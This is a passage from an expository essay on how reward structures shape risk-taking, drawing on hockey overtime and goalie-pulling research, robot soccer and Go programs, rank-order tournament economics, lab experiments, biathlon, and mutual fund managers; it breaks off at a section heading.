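*Fit to be Tied* (Abrevaya, 2004) treated the change as a natural experiment. An earlier version of the study, reported in Purdue News' *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (2002), used 7,821 regular-season games from 1995–96 to 2001–02. Shots on goal rose 37.5%, from 3.97 to 5.46 per overtime, and the share of overtimes that ended in a tie fell from 71.1% to 55.5%.

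NHL teams evidently did not get stuck in the cautious equilibrium that a win-only reward allows. But in the same season, the league also cut overtime skaters from five a side to four, which leaves more open ice and should produce more shots whatever a tie is worth. Both changes applied to every overtime from then on, so the overtime figures cannot show how much of the difference came from the change in points.

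The new rule had the opposite effect on the value of reaching overtime. Teams still shared two points when a game ended in regulation, but they now shared three when it ended with an overtime goal. Since 55.5% of overtimes ended in a tie, two evenly matched teams could expect about 1.22 points each from going to overtime, compared with exactly 1 before. Being level at the end of regulation was therefore worth about 0.61 of a regulation win, up from 0.5.

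A team that is level late in regulation should now try to settle the game before overtime only if it expects to win more than about 61% of the games settled that way. Two equal teams cannot both expect this, so both do better by waiting for overtime. The share of games that reached overtime rose from 19.8% to 22.2%, which limited the fall in ties. Ties made up 14.1% of all games before the change and, based on the overtime figures, about 12.3% afterwards. They would have fallen to 11% if games had reached overtime only as often as before.

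This part of the evidence is easier to attribute to the points. Without the extra point, two equal teams would share two points however overtime ended, so playing four a side would not by itself give them a reason to seek overtime. Once the extra point exists, four-a-side play makes overtime more attractive, because more overtimes end with three points shared between the teams. The main rival explanation is a general fall in scoring, which would also leave more games level after regulation. Abrevaya's comparison has no second league to rule this out.

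Comparing games against different opponents offers a partial check. The NHL has two conferences, and teams compete for playoff places within their own. Giving a point to a rival in the same conference can hurt a team's playoff chances, while giving one to a team in the other conference barely affects them. In the model in Easton and Rockerbie's *Overtime! Rules and Incentives in the National Hockey League* (2005), the rule's effects depend on this distinction and on the teams' relative quality. Carleton University's *Are economics driving NHL's shootout motives* reports that games between conferences produced more ties, and that teams scored few goals in the last minutes of level games. A league-wide fall in scoring would not obviously affect games between conferences more than others.

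A strong team may still prefer to settle the game in regulation. Abrevaya's model implied that every team would benefit from defending late in a tied game. Longley and Sankaran (2007) replied in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey* with a model in which this is not always true. One reason is the 61% threshold, which a clear favorite could expect to exceed.

The league could have kept its overtime rule and awarded three points for a win in regulation. If the same share of overtimes ended in ties, a tie at the end of regulation would be worth an average of 1.22 points to each team, or about 0.41 of a regulation win. Evenly matched teams would again have a reason to try to settle the game in regulation.

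## Why the score and the time left change how much risk pays

Raising the value of a tie removes a level team's reason to gamble, but not a losing team's. Under chess scoring, McMillen and Veloso's robots play a balanced strategy when the score is level. With one step left, they still attack if they are a goal down and defend if they are a goal up, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin. A two-goal loss gets the same reward as a one-goal loss, so a team that is behind has little to lose by conceding again. Likewise, a team that is ahead has little to gain by scoring again.

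### Solving a timed game backward

McMillen and Veloso calculated the best play for each score at each step of a 120-step game. If the designer wanted the highest average goal difference, the team would use the balanced play for the whole game, because it has the best average.

To get the best result instead, the team has to consider the score and the time left. McMillen and Veloso first add both to the description of each situation, so that being a goal down with 60 steps left and being a goal down with 5 left are separate situations, each with its own best play. They then remove all rewards during the game and give their 1/0/−1 reward only at the end.

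The program solves this larger problem backward. With no steps left, the value of each score is its reward. With one step left, the program averages over the possible results of each play and picks the play with the highest average. Those highest averages become the values it uses for two steps left, and so on back to the start. A 120-step game has about 43,200 situations, which a computer can handle easily. A learning agent also needs to know the score and the time left. If it cannot tell how much time is left, it has to treat a one-goal deficit the same way in the first minute and the last.

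A team that always plays a balanced strategy wins 44.2% of 120-step games, loses 44.2% and ties 11.6%. The best policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%. It stays balanced while the score is close, attacks when it is well behind and defends when it is well ahead. As time runs out, it switches at smaller deficits and leads.

Most of the benefit of considering the score comes late in the game. In a test on 60 randomly generated games, a team that ignored the score until 80 steps remained averaged 0.161 on the 1/0/−1 scale, compared with 0.170 for the full solution. A team that considered the score throughout, but could change its play only every 15 steps, averaged 0.096.

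### What the next goal is worth

The best play depends on how much the team would gain by scoring next and how much it would lose by conceding. Switching from the balanced play to the offensive one raises the chance of scoring on that step by 20 percentage points and the chance of conceding by 45. The switch therefore helps only if the gain from scoring is more than 2.25 times the loss from conceding. Switching from the balanced play to the defensive one lowers the chance of scoring by 4 percentage points and the chance of conceding by 3, so it helps only if the loss from conceding is more than 1.33 times the gain from scoring.

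With two steps left and chess scoring, the robots' probabilities give the following values, measured in wins.

| Score | Scoring gains | Conceding costs | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | 0.01 | 0.49 | Defensive |
| Level | 0.49 | 0.375 | Balanced |
| One goal behind | 0.375 | 0.125 | Offensive |

Under a win-only reward, a level team would gain 0.73 by scoring and lose 0.25 by conceding, which is enough to make it attack. The value of a tie changes the score at which a team starts to gamble, but teams are still bold when behind and cautious when ahead.

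Early in a long game with a close score, scoring a goal helps the team about as much as conceding one hurts it, so neither switch helps. The value of a tie also matters less at that point, because the game is less likely to end in one. With balanced play, more than 80% of two-step games end in a tie, compared with only 11.6% of 120-step games.

### Winning more often while being outscored

A policy that accepts a worse goal difference in exchange for better results can beat a stronger opponent. McMillen and Veloso generated 5,000 random versions of the game in which every play was more likely to lead to a goal against the team than a goal for it. Scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a team that maximized its goal difference averaged −0.0659, so it lost slightly more often than it won, while a team that maximized its result averaged 0.1971.

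These results overstate the method's benefit because the opponent never reacts. If two equally good teams both adjusted to the score and the clock, neither could expect to win more often than it lost. The gain also requires a choice between low-variance and high-variance plays, so a team with only one way to play can't adjust its risk when it falls behind.

McMillen's thesis tests the idea in a simulated game of Capture the Flag between teams of five. Against one defensive opponent, a team that adjusted its risk to the score won 935 of 3,000 games, lost 775 and tied the rest, even though the opponent scored more points per game (0.76 to 0.51). The team won by an average of 1.04 points and lost by an average of 2.22, because it protected small leads and took risks to recover when it was behind.

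McMillen also tried an all-defense play on real four-legged robots. Over 12 ten-minute games, it reduced the opponents' goals from 42 to 22, but the team scored none, compared with 35 when it played normally. This would be a terrible way to play a whole match. It makes sense for a team that already has a lead, and the calculated policy uses it whenever the team is ahead. (McMillen could not test that policy extensively on the robots, three of which had broken during the experiments.)

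All of this is good play if the designer cares only about the result, but it is reckless if the score measures something the designer values for its own sake. McMillen suggests retirement planning as another application, where the goal is to maximize the chance of having a certain sum by a certain age. Someone who followed that goal literally and was slightly short just before retiring would bet most of their savings to close the gap, like the trading agent with its $120 target. Fund managers who trail their rivals can be tempted to take similar risks.

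A designer who cares about both the result and the margin can combine them in one reward. One of McMillen's rewards gives *k* for a one-point win, plus 1 for each further point of margin, 0 for a tie and −*k* for any loss. The table shows the calculated effects against two Capture the Flag opponents, a balanced one that is hard to beat and an attacking one that is easier to beat.

| Reward | Balanced opponent: wins minus losses | Average winning margin | Attacking opponent: wins minus losses | Average winning margin |
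|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 13.1% | 1.34 | 62.9% | 2.42 |
| Mixed, *k* = 10 | 13.1% | 1.35 | 61.6% | 3.13 |
| Mixed, *k* = 1 | 2.2% | 1.76 | 59.5% | 3.29 |

With *k* = 10, the team runs up the score against the weaker opponent and gives up very little against the stronger one. With *k* = 1, it never switches to defense to protect a lead, and it loses most of its advantage over the balanced opponent. McMillen leaves the choice of *k* to the designer. Neither value discourages heavy defeats, because every loss still counts the same.

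### Points and wins in Go

In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, so a designer can train a program on the result or on the points margin. *SAI* (2019), which describes a Go program of that name, observes that programs trained on the result play carelessly in both won and lost positions, because once the chance of winning is close to 0 or 1, it no longer separates good moves from bad ones.

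While the result is still open, such a program should behave like the robots. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) shows that in two-player games with an element of chance, the best policy for winning treats uncertainty differently depending on whether it is ahead or behind. When losing, it chooses actions that increase the variance of the final score.

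Go has no dice, so extending this result to Go takes a further argument. Pasqualini and colleagues propose that, because no program can calculate a complicated position exactly, the program's uncertainty about the outcome acts like chance. They checked this idea in an AlphaZero-like program with the help of a human expert. The check supports their proposal but is weaker evidence than the mathematical result for games of chance.

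A program that maximizes its average margin treats a point the same at every score. Suppose it can take a certain win by half a point or start a fight that wins by 30 points one time in ten and otherwise loses by 2. The fight gains 1.2 points on average, more than the certain half point, so the program fights, and its chance of winning falls from 100% to 10%. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) warns that rewarding the score difference would weaken play for this reason.

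Leela Zero Score's attempts to enlarge its score in balanced positions may have been mistakes of this kind. A program trained to maximize its margin also errs in the other direction, taking fewer risks when it is behind than a program trained to win.

KataGo, another Go program, combines the two rewards. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus a smaller amount that rises with the score and levels off at large margins. The score-based amount rewards taking easy points. Because that amount levels off, an unlikely win by a huge margin adds little to the average reward, so there is less incentive to gamble on one.

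The earlier SAI paper proposes a different solution, in which the program still maximizes its chance of winning but with virtual bonus points added to or subtracted from its score. A program that is far ahead could be given a handicap so that it has to keep playing well to win. But a handicap that cancels the whole lead would make the program play as if the game were level, and it might then risk a real win.

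### When to pull the goaltender

An ice hockey coach whose team is behind can replace the goaltender with a sixth attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, estimate the odds of this gamble from the NHL's 2015–16 season. When both teams are at full strength, each has a 0.65% chance of scoring in ten seconds. If one team pulls its goaltender, its chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%. On average, the team that pulls its goaltender concedes about 0.14 more goals per minute than it scores.

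Asness and Brown solve the game backward in ten-second steps, much as McMillen and Veloso do. In each step, pulling the goaltender adds 1.32 percentage points to the team's chance of scoring and 3.65 to its chance of conceding, so it is worthwhile when scoring would help the team more than about 2.8 times as much as conceding would hurt it. A team one goal down reaches that point with 6 minutes and 10 seconds left.

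A team two goals down should pull its goaltender with 13 minutes left. If it then scores, the goaltender should return until 6:10 is left. A team three goals down should pull its goaltender before the end of the second period, and a team four down can do so at any time, though Asness and Brown accept that their assumptions are less reliable that early in a game.

The best time to pull the goaltender also depends on how often teams score. If every scoring rate were halved, a team one goal down should pull its goaltender with more than 12 minutes left, because it would be less likely to score the goal it needs while waiting. If every rate doubled, it should wait until about three minutes were left.

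Asness and Brown say that the exact value of a tie doesn't affect the decision, as long as a tie is better than a loss, because a losing team has to draw level before it can win. This is a good approximation. Under NHL rules, a tie at the end of regulation is worth about 1.5 points out of 2 to each team on average, so an equalizer with several minutes left is worth less than one at the end, because the tie may not last. If a tie were worth half a win, two equal teams would value a level score the same at any time, and the losing team would have slightly more reason to pull its goaltender early.

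Under a win-only reward, the argument doesn't apply. A tied team that needs a win has to outscore its opponent by one from then on, as does a team one goal down that values a tie as much as a win. So the tied team should also pull its goaltender with several minutes left. By this standard, Tortorella was, if anything, late when he pulled the Flyers' goaltender with about three minutes left.

### How solid the recommended time is

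The recommendation of 6:10 depends on teams with an extra attacker scoring at the same rate as in the data. Those data come mostly from the last minute or two of games, and coaches can wait until their team has the puck, so the rate might be lower over six minutes. Asness and Brown calculate that if the extra attacker raised the team's scoring rate to only 1.48% instead of 1.97%, the best time to pull the goaltender would be with about four minutes left. The rate would have to fall by 60%, to barely more than the rate with a goaltender, for it to be right to wait until the last minute.

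Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, built a more detailed simulation that includes home advantage and penalties. A coach may do better to wait for an opponent's penalty before pulling the goaltender, because six attackers would then face only four defenders. But pulling the goaltender also seems to draw penalties from the defending team. In 652 minutes with an empty net during the 2007–08 season, referees penalized the defending team 84 times and the team with the extra attacker 44 times.

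In one case Beaudoin and Swartz simulated, an away hockey team was a goal down with three minutes left. The team earned an average of 0.205 points if its coach followed the usual practice of waiting until the last minute to pull the goaltender, and 0.253 if the coach did so at once and left the net empty until the team drew level. They compared a limited set of strategies, so the simulation supports pulling the goaltender with three minutes left but doesn't show that this is the best time.

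The position of the puck matters as well. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* adds it to Asness and Brown's model. The paper assumes that a coach who has pulled the goaltender cannot reverse the decision for about a minute, and that a team cannot concede during the first ten seconds if the puck starts in the opponent's zone. The table compares the resulting pull times with when coaches typically pulled the goaltender in 2007–08, as measured by Beaudoin and Swartz.

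| | One goal down | Two goals down |
|---|---|---|
| Asness and Brown | 6:10 | 13:00 |
| Zaman and Tan, puck in the opponent's zone | 9:10 | 19:40 |
| Zaman and Tan, puck in the middle | 5:30 | 12:40 |
| Zaman and Tan, puck in the team's own zone | 0:10 | 0:20 |
| Typical coach, 2007–08 | 1:00 | 1:30 |

The models' estimates differ by several minutes, but all imply that coaches usually wait too long, except when the puck is in the team's own zone, where an immediate goal against is most likely.

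### Why coaches wait

Coaches have moved toward the recommended times, but slowly. TSN (2018) dates the first big change to the 2014–15 season, around the time research on the subject began to circulate publicly. The average time left when coaches pulled the goaltender rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:46 in 2019–20, then fell to 1:37 in 2021, according to figures compiled by data analyst Meghan Hall and reported in the Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*.

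Teams that pulled their goalie erased 13.5% of one-goal deficits in 2013–14 and 18.1% in 2021. Pulling the goalie earlier probably helped, since it gave teams more time to score, but league-wide changes in scoring could also have contributed.

Asness and Brown estimate that the best policy for pulling the goaltender earns about four points more over an 82-game season than never pulling him. Beaudoin and Swartz compare bolder policies with what coaches already did and find a gain of only 1 to 1.5 points, which can still decide which teams reach the playoffs.

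Coaches give up these points partly because fans and employers don't judge them only by points. In a 2009 playoff game, the Quebec Remparts, a junior team coached by former star goaltender Patrick Roy, fell behind 3–0. With just over 12 minutes left and two opponents serving penalties, Roy pulled the goaltender to attack with six players against three. The Remparts conceded into the empty net and lost 4–1, and some fans called the decision "stupid" on radio shows. Beaudoin and Swartz's simulation suggests that in the NHL, Roy's approach would have raised the team's expected points from 0.066 to 0.081. They caution that the junior league's higher scoring might favor waiting longer to pull the goaltender.

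Asness and Brown argue that people blame coaches more for losing after a bold decision than after a cautious one. A coach who pulls the goaltender with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that the team came close. Both defeats count the same in the standings, but the first may do more harm to the coach's reputation. A coach who wants to avoid a heavy defeat therefore has a reward that includes the margin, and good reason to be more cautious than the standings alone would justify.

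## How competing against many rivals for few prizes rewards risk

A hockey team has to outscore only one opponent at a time, but a salesperson competing for the only bonus in an office of twenty has to beat nineteen colleagues, and finishing second pays no more than finishing last. Economists call a scheme that pays people by their rank among rivals a tournament. When a tournament has few prizes, even a contestant who is as good as the others is in much the same position as a losing team.

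*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares paying workers by rank with paying them for each unit of output, which it models as effort plus luck. Paying by rank is practical because an employer can often see who did best without being able to measure how much each person produced. The gap between the prizes gives people a reason to work, and the employer can adjust it. The model treats luck as outside the workers' control, but in many jobs people can choose how much their results depend on it.

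### When fewer than half can win

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, give a simple rule for contests in which a fixed share of the contestants win. A contestant gains by making their results more spread out if fewer than half win, and less spread out if more than half win. When few win, an average result falls short, so an average contestant needs an unusually good one. When most win, an average result is enough, and only an unusually bad one loses.

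A new calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the field is large and everyone's results follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. One contestant then doubles the standard deviation of their results but keeps the same average.

| Who wins | Chance with the usual spread | Chance with double the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Top 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 80% | 80% | 66% |

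The cutoff for the top 10% is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. For the contestant with double the spread, the same cutoff is only 0.64 standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed result exceeds it about 26% of the time.

In the top-10% contest, this contestant's average could also fall by 1.28 of the original standard deviations before their chance of winning dropped back to 10%. Normally, 90% of the field beats a result that low, so an employer who cares about average output would call this reckless.

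Rivals can do the same. Gaba and colleagues find that when few contestants win, the riskier choice is best whatever the others do. In the example, this holds even if doubling the spread lowers a contestant's average by one standard deviation. The first contestant to double it raises their chance of winning from 10% to 12.7%. Once everyone else has doubled theirs, the score needed to win is higher, and a contestant who stays with the safe approach wins only 5.9% of the time. So everyone switches, each wins 10% of the time as before, and the average result is one standard deviation worse.

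Variance helps a contestant only if rivals don't share it, because contestants who all make the same bet rise and fall together and their ranking doesn't change. Gaba and colleagues therefore advise contestants to bet differently from their rivals when prizes are few and similarly when prizes are many. Suppose half the variance in everyone's results comes from a shared factor, such as the state of the market. If one contestant replaces the shared part with independent luck of the same size, their chance of a top-10% finish rises from 10% to about 23%, and their chance of a top-80% finish falls from 80% to about 69%. The variance of their results stays the same, so monitoring variance alone would not detect the change.

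### When contestants choose both effort and risk

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), two contestants choose how hard to work and how much risk to take, with no penalty for risk. Half of the contestants win, so under the share-of-winners rule two equal rivals have no reason to prefer more or less spread. Risk matters here because it weakens the link between effort and winning.

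Let each contestant's output be their effort *e* plus normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ. The first contestant then wins with probability

Φ[(*e*₁ − *e*₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If the two work equally hard and both standard deviations are 1, an extra tenth of a unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. If both standard deviations are 2, it adds only 1.4 points. Effort costs the same in either case, so people put in less of it when results depend more on luck.

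Risk can also take the place of effort. When both standard deviations are 1, a contestant who is one unit of effort behind wins 24% of the time. If they raise their own standard deviation to 10, they win 46% of the time. With enough risk, someone who does no work can bring their chance of winning as close to 50% as they like.

If two contestants can take unlimited risk, neither works. By taking enough risk, each can secure almost half the prize on average without any effort, so neither will accept less than half after subtracting the burden of effort. Because there is only one prize, both can get half only if neither makes any effort. Both must also take unlimited risk, because at any finite spread of outcomes a little effort would still improve a contestant's odds, and the first bit of effort is almost no burden.

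Real risks have limits, but even limited risk can lead to a milder version of the same outcome. Suppose that two contestants choose their risk, see each other's choice and then decide how hard to work. Both get the same return on effort, so they work equally hard and each wins half the time, however much risk either takes. Extra risk lowers the effort that both find worthwhile. Since each can then work less without winning less often, both take as much risk as they can. With a prize of 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, each contestant puts in about 0.28 units of effort if the ceiling on σ is 1, and 0.14 if it is 2.

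High risk lets the contestants all work less, which hurts the employer. This depends on their choosing risk before effort. If they chose both at once, a contestant whose rival was taking the maximum risk could gain by cutting their own risk and working slightly harder. As a remedy, Hvide suggests giving the prize for moderate output instead of the highest.

### How a floor under results restores effort

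In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) also let contestants choose both effort and risk, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, giving the whole prize budget to the winner maximizes average effort. In an earlier version (2022), they point to two differences from Hvide's assumptions. Output cannot fall below a floor, such as zero, and contestants can add any fair gamble (one that leaves the average unchanged) to their output instead of choosing only its variance.

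The floor on output is probably the main reason contestants still need to make an effort. In a fair gamble, any chance of a better result must come with some chance of a worse one. A contestant who has made no effort has an output of zero, and if output can't go any lower, they have nothing to gamble with. Without the floor, the freedom to design gambles would only make Hvide's problem worse. Someone who had done no work could accept a 1% chance of −99 for a 99% chance of +1, and then multiply both outcomes by a thousand.

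Most models of effort assume that each extra unit costs more than the last. In that case a contestant does best to work at a steady level and leave the variation to the gamble. Kim and colleagues show that the level *x* satisfies

*x* × *c*′(*x*) = 1/*n*,

where *c*′(*x*) is the cost of one more unit of effort and *n* is the number of contestants, with the total prize budget set at 1. The division of the prizes doesn't appear in the formula. As long as last place earns nothing, a single big prize produces exactly the same effort as several smaller ones, so it "maximizes" effort only in the sense that nothing else does better.

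A single prize raises average effort when each extra unit of effort is easier than the last. But contestants in that situation have no use for gambles, because varying their effort directly is no harder. Kim and colleagues also prove that a single prize is best when extra effort switches once between getting harder and getting easier. In that case, contestants may both gamble and vary their effort directly. The result strongly supports the claim that winner-take-all prizes don't reduce effort, but gives weaker support to the claim that they increase it.

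The spread of results depends on the prizes. With rising marginal costs and a single prize, a contestant whose output is *y* beats all the others with probability *y*/(*nx*), where *n* is the number of contestants, *x* is the average output, and the maximum output is *nx*. With two contestants, results are spread evenly between zero and twice the average. With ten, half of each contestant's results fall below 2% of the average, and the maximum is ten times the average.

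The organizer may want contestants to take risks. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held to find the best locomotive design. *Cycloped*, which was powered by a horse, was a fairly predictable entry. *Novelty* might have been extraordinarily powerful or failed spectacularly, and *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won. An organizer can ignore the failures if it needs only one good design, as the railway did, but not if every contestant's results matter to it. Kim and colleagues accept that an organizer who dislikes variability may do better to share out the prizes.

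Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026) supports the same general conclusion under different assumptions. In its model, contestants choose a probability distribution over performance levels from 0 to 1 and incur a cost that depends on the distribution. For a broad class of costs, in which successive improvements in performance never become more costly, more unequal prizes make performance both higher on average and riskier. They spread out a contestant's costs, making very low and very high ones more common, but leave the average cost the same. Since high performance is relatively low-cost in this model, the wider spread raises average performance.

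Whitmeyer also argues that more effort is not always better. In a patent race, each firm values the whole prize, but society gains only the time saved by not waiting for a rival's breakthrough. Firms therefore spend too much on speed, and breakthroughs come earlier than a planner weighing the costs would choose.

Both of these models put a floor on how badly a contestant can do, so neither refutes Hvide. Whether Hvide's result applies to a given job depends largely on whether failing badly does more damage than doing nothing. A student can't score below zero in most exams, but a trader can lose an employer's money and a lawyer can lose an employer's clients. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) describes a law firm associate who works 80 to 100 hours a week to become a partner and one evening emails one client's confidential information to another, which leaves the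 firm worse off than if the associate had gone home.

### Contests in the laboratory

The share-of-winners rule also changes when contestants can design their own gambles. Gaba and colleagues' advice to take either as much risk as possible or none depends on symmetric distributions, in which a good surprise is as likely as an equally large bad one. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) allows any distribution with a given average and no negative results. Contestants then take some risk in every contest, and the share of winners determines the shape of the distribution they choose. Their results should usually be poor and occasionally excellent when few win, but usually a little above average and occasionally terrible when most win.

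Fang and colleagues tested this on 336 students at Wuhan University in 2023. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. The distribution's average could not exceed 9. A student could put every marker on 9 to guarantee that score, or balance some high scores with low ones. The computer then drew a score from each distribution, ranked the group and awarded the prizes. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, and the students received the prize from one round chosen at random.

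The table compares predicted and observed results for the seven versions of the contest. Skewness is positive when rare extreme results lie above the average and negative when they lie below it.

| Prizes, last place to first | Standard deviation: predicted | Observed | Skewness: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
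| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

Among the four-person contests, the spread rises steadily as more of the money goes to the winner, and it is more than twice as wide with a single winner as with a single loser. The differences between the second and third rows and between the fourth and fifth are small enough to be chance. Adding two rivals to a two-person contest without adding a prize raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2, which is the most direct evidence that having more rivals encourages risk.

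The results did not support one prediction, that scores would be more spread out with three winners among six students than with one winner of two. With more rivals, the winning score is easier to guess, so students should have avoided scores just below it. The observed spread was slightly smaller, but not significantly. Students in the two-person contest often bet on higher scores than they needed to win, which may have hidden the effect. In the contests with the most unequal prizes, students also took less risk than the theory predicted.

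The experiment shows that people choose more spread when the prizes favor it. But the safe and risky distributions had the same average, so the experiment can't show whether the students would have accepted a lower average for a better chance of winning.

In *Grind or Gamble?* (2016), Andersson, Holm and Wengström charged participants for taking more risk. The 237 participants, in groups of three at the University of Copenhagen, chose how much effort and spread to buy, from 0 to 30 units of each at the same price. The instructions compared the contest to firing an old cannon as far as possible. Effort moved the cannon forward, which made every shot land farther away, while spread lengthened the barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely.

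Each of the four prize schemes paid out 360 Danish crowns in total. Second place is the safe outcome, so its value, on a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first, works like the value of a tie.

| Prizes, first to last | Value of second place | Effort: predicted | Observed | Spread: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 1/2 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
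| 150, 120, 90 | 1/2 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 1 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |

Participants bought significantly more spread when the winner took everything than under any other scheme, but they did not work significantly harder than under the schemes that paid 210 or 180 for first place. An organizer who dislikes risk would have done better to punish the loser and reward the other two equally.

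The extra risk was modest, however. Before anyone bought spread, luck could move a shot by up to 50 units either way. The average purchase raised that to 55.5 when the winner took everything and to 53.8 when there was a single loser. People also bought some spread under schemes where the theory gave them no reason to, and they bought less of it as they gained experience, so some of the buying was probably due to confusion. Those who worked hardest tended to buy the most spread, so an organizer who dismissed the biggest risk-takers would also lose some of the best workers.

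Hvide's prediction has had only partial support. In a 2010 experiment by Nieken, summarized by Andersson and colleagues, pairs of participants chose high or low risk and then decided how hard to work. Those who chose high risk worked less, as Hvide's model implies. But after 27 rounds about half of the participants still weren't choosing high risk, and people ignored their rival's risk when deciding how hard to work. The outcome Hvide predicted requires both contestants to see that high risk on either side makes effort less worthwhile, and many apparently didn't.

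### Biathletes before the last shots

Professional biathletes face a similar choice. They ski five laps and stop after each of the first four to shoot at five targets. In the races Gürtler and colleagues studied, each miss adds a 150-meter penalty loop. Skiing fast into the shooting range saves time but makes it harder to hold the rifle steady. In the paper's model, extra speed widens the spread of results without changing the average. The model predicts that athletes will take more risk when they have more rivals and when those rivals are closer, because a cautious athlete in a tight group has almost no chance of winning.

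Gürtler and colleagues tested the prediction on 130 World Cup races from the 2016/17 to 2021/22 seasons. They measured how fast athletes skied the last stretch before the final round of shooting, and adjusted for the race and for each athlete's usual level that season and performance earlier that day. Athletes with one rival up to five seconds ahead skied about 0.2 standard deviations faster than those with nobody that close in front. One rival up to five seconds behind had a much smaller effect, about 0.05 standard deviations.

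Drafting could explain part of this. A skier close behind another meets less wind, which would also make rivals in front matter more than rivals behind. Gürtler and colleagues reply that the effect was larger on the fourth lap than on the third, although drafting should have helped equally on both. They also asked athletes about their willingness to take risks, and found that adjusting for the answers did not change the main results.

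It is less clear that the faster skiing was a gamble. Athletes who skied the stretch one standard deviation faster missed about 6% more shots. In the men's mass start at the 2017 World Championships, one standard deviation was 2.9 seconds, and the average athlete missed 0.63 of the last five shots, so the extra speed would have added about 0.04 misses. Penalty times in that race suggest that each miss added 20 to 30 seconds. The athlete would gain 2.9 seconds on the snow and lose about one second on average to penalties, so skiing faster looks like a good bet. The true loss may be larger, because athletes who are having a good day tend to ski fast and shoot well, and because a hard fourth lap leaves less energy for the fifth.

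## Whether fund managers take more risk to climb the rankings

A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and its manager usually earns more as the fund grows. New money goes mostly to funds near the top of the yearly rankings. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) found that stock funds in the top 5% of their category grew by nearly 12% over the following year from new money alone. Investors are slower to leave bad funds than to join good ones. *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking* (Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, 2001) explains that a manager who is trailing at mid-year therefore has much to gain by catching up and little to lose by falling further behind. The idea that such managers take more risk in the second half of the year is called the tournament hypothesis.

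Suppose a manager's pay is a fixed percentage of the fund's assets. A top finish attracts new money worth 12% of the fund, a middling finish attracts none, and investors withdraw 3% after a bottom finish. If a top finish counts as a win worth 1 and a bottom finish as a loss worth 0, a middling finish is a tie worth 3/15, or 0.2. A gamble between a top and a bottom finish therefore needs only a one-in-five chance of reaching the top to match a middling finish.

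But the manager also earns fees on the money already in the fund. If the investments gain 10% in a top year, break even in a middling one and lose 10% in a bottom one, the fund's size changes by +22%, 0 and −13%. A middling finish is then worth 13/35, or 0.37, slightly more than a draw in football. This is a softened version of a win-only reward. It also differs in that many funds win new money each year and a manager who finishes near the bottom may lose the job.

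Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how new money responded to the performance of growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. The shape of this flow-performance relation gave some managers a reason to raise their risk late in the year and others a reason to lower it, depending on their return so far.

### The first evidence

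Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested the hypothesis on 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. For each fund, they divided the volatility (standard deviation) of monthly returns in the later part of the year by the volatility in the earlier part. They then classed each fund as above or below the median on both its early return and this ratio. If early performance had no effect on later risk, a quarter of the funds would have a below-median early return and an above-median ratio.

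Over the whole sample, the share of funds that were trailing and had an above-median ratio was significantly above a quarter. According to Goriaev and colleagues, it rose from 22.43% in 1980–82 to 31.22% in 1989–91. Since half of all funds are trailing by definition, this means that 45% of trailing funds had an above-median ratio in the earlier period and about 62% did in the later one, compared with 38% of leading funds in the later period. Brown and colleagues attribute the change to the growth of the industry and to investors paying more attention to performance.

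This method counts funds, so it doesn't measure how much volatility changed. It also compares trailing funds with leading ones, so the same counts could arise if trailing managers kept their risk the same and leading managers cut theirs.

Chevalier and Ellison used more direct evidence, the lists of stocks that funds held in September and December of the same year. They found that managers changed how risky these holdings were in line with their incentives. But the result depended on how they measured risk. When they used the funds' monthly returns instead of their holdings, risk rose more in the funds with the better start, as Goriaev and colleagues report.

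### Why later tests disagreed

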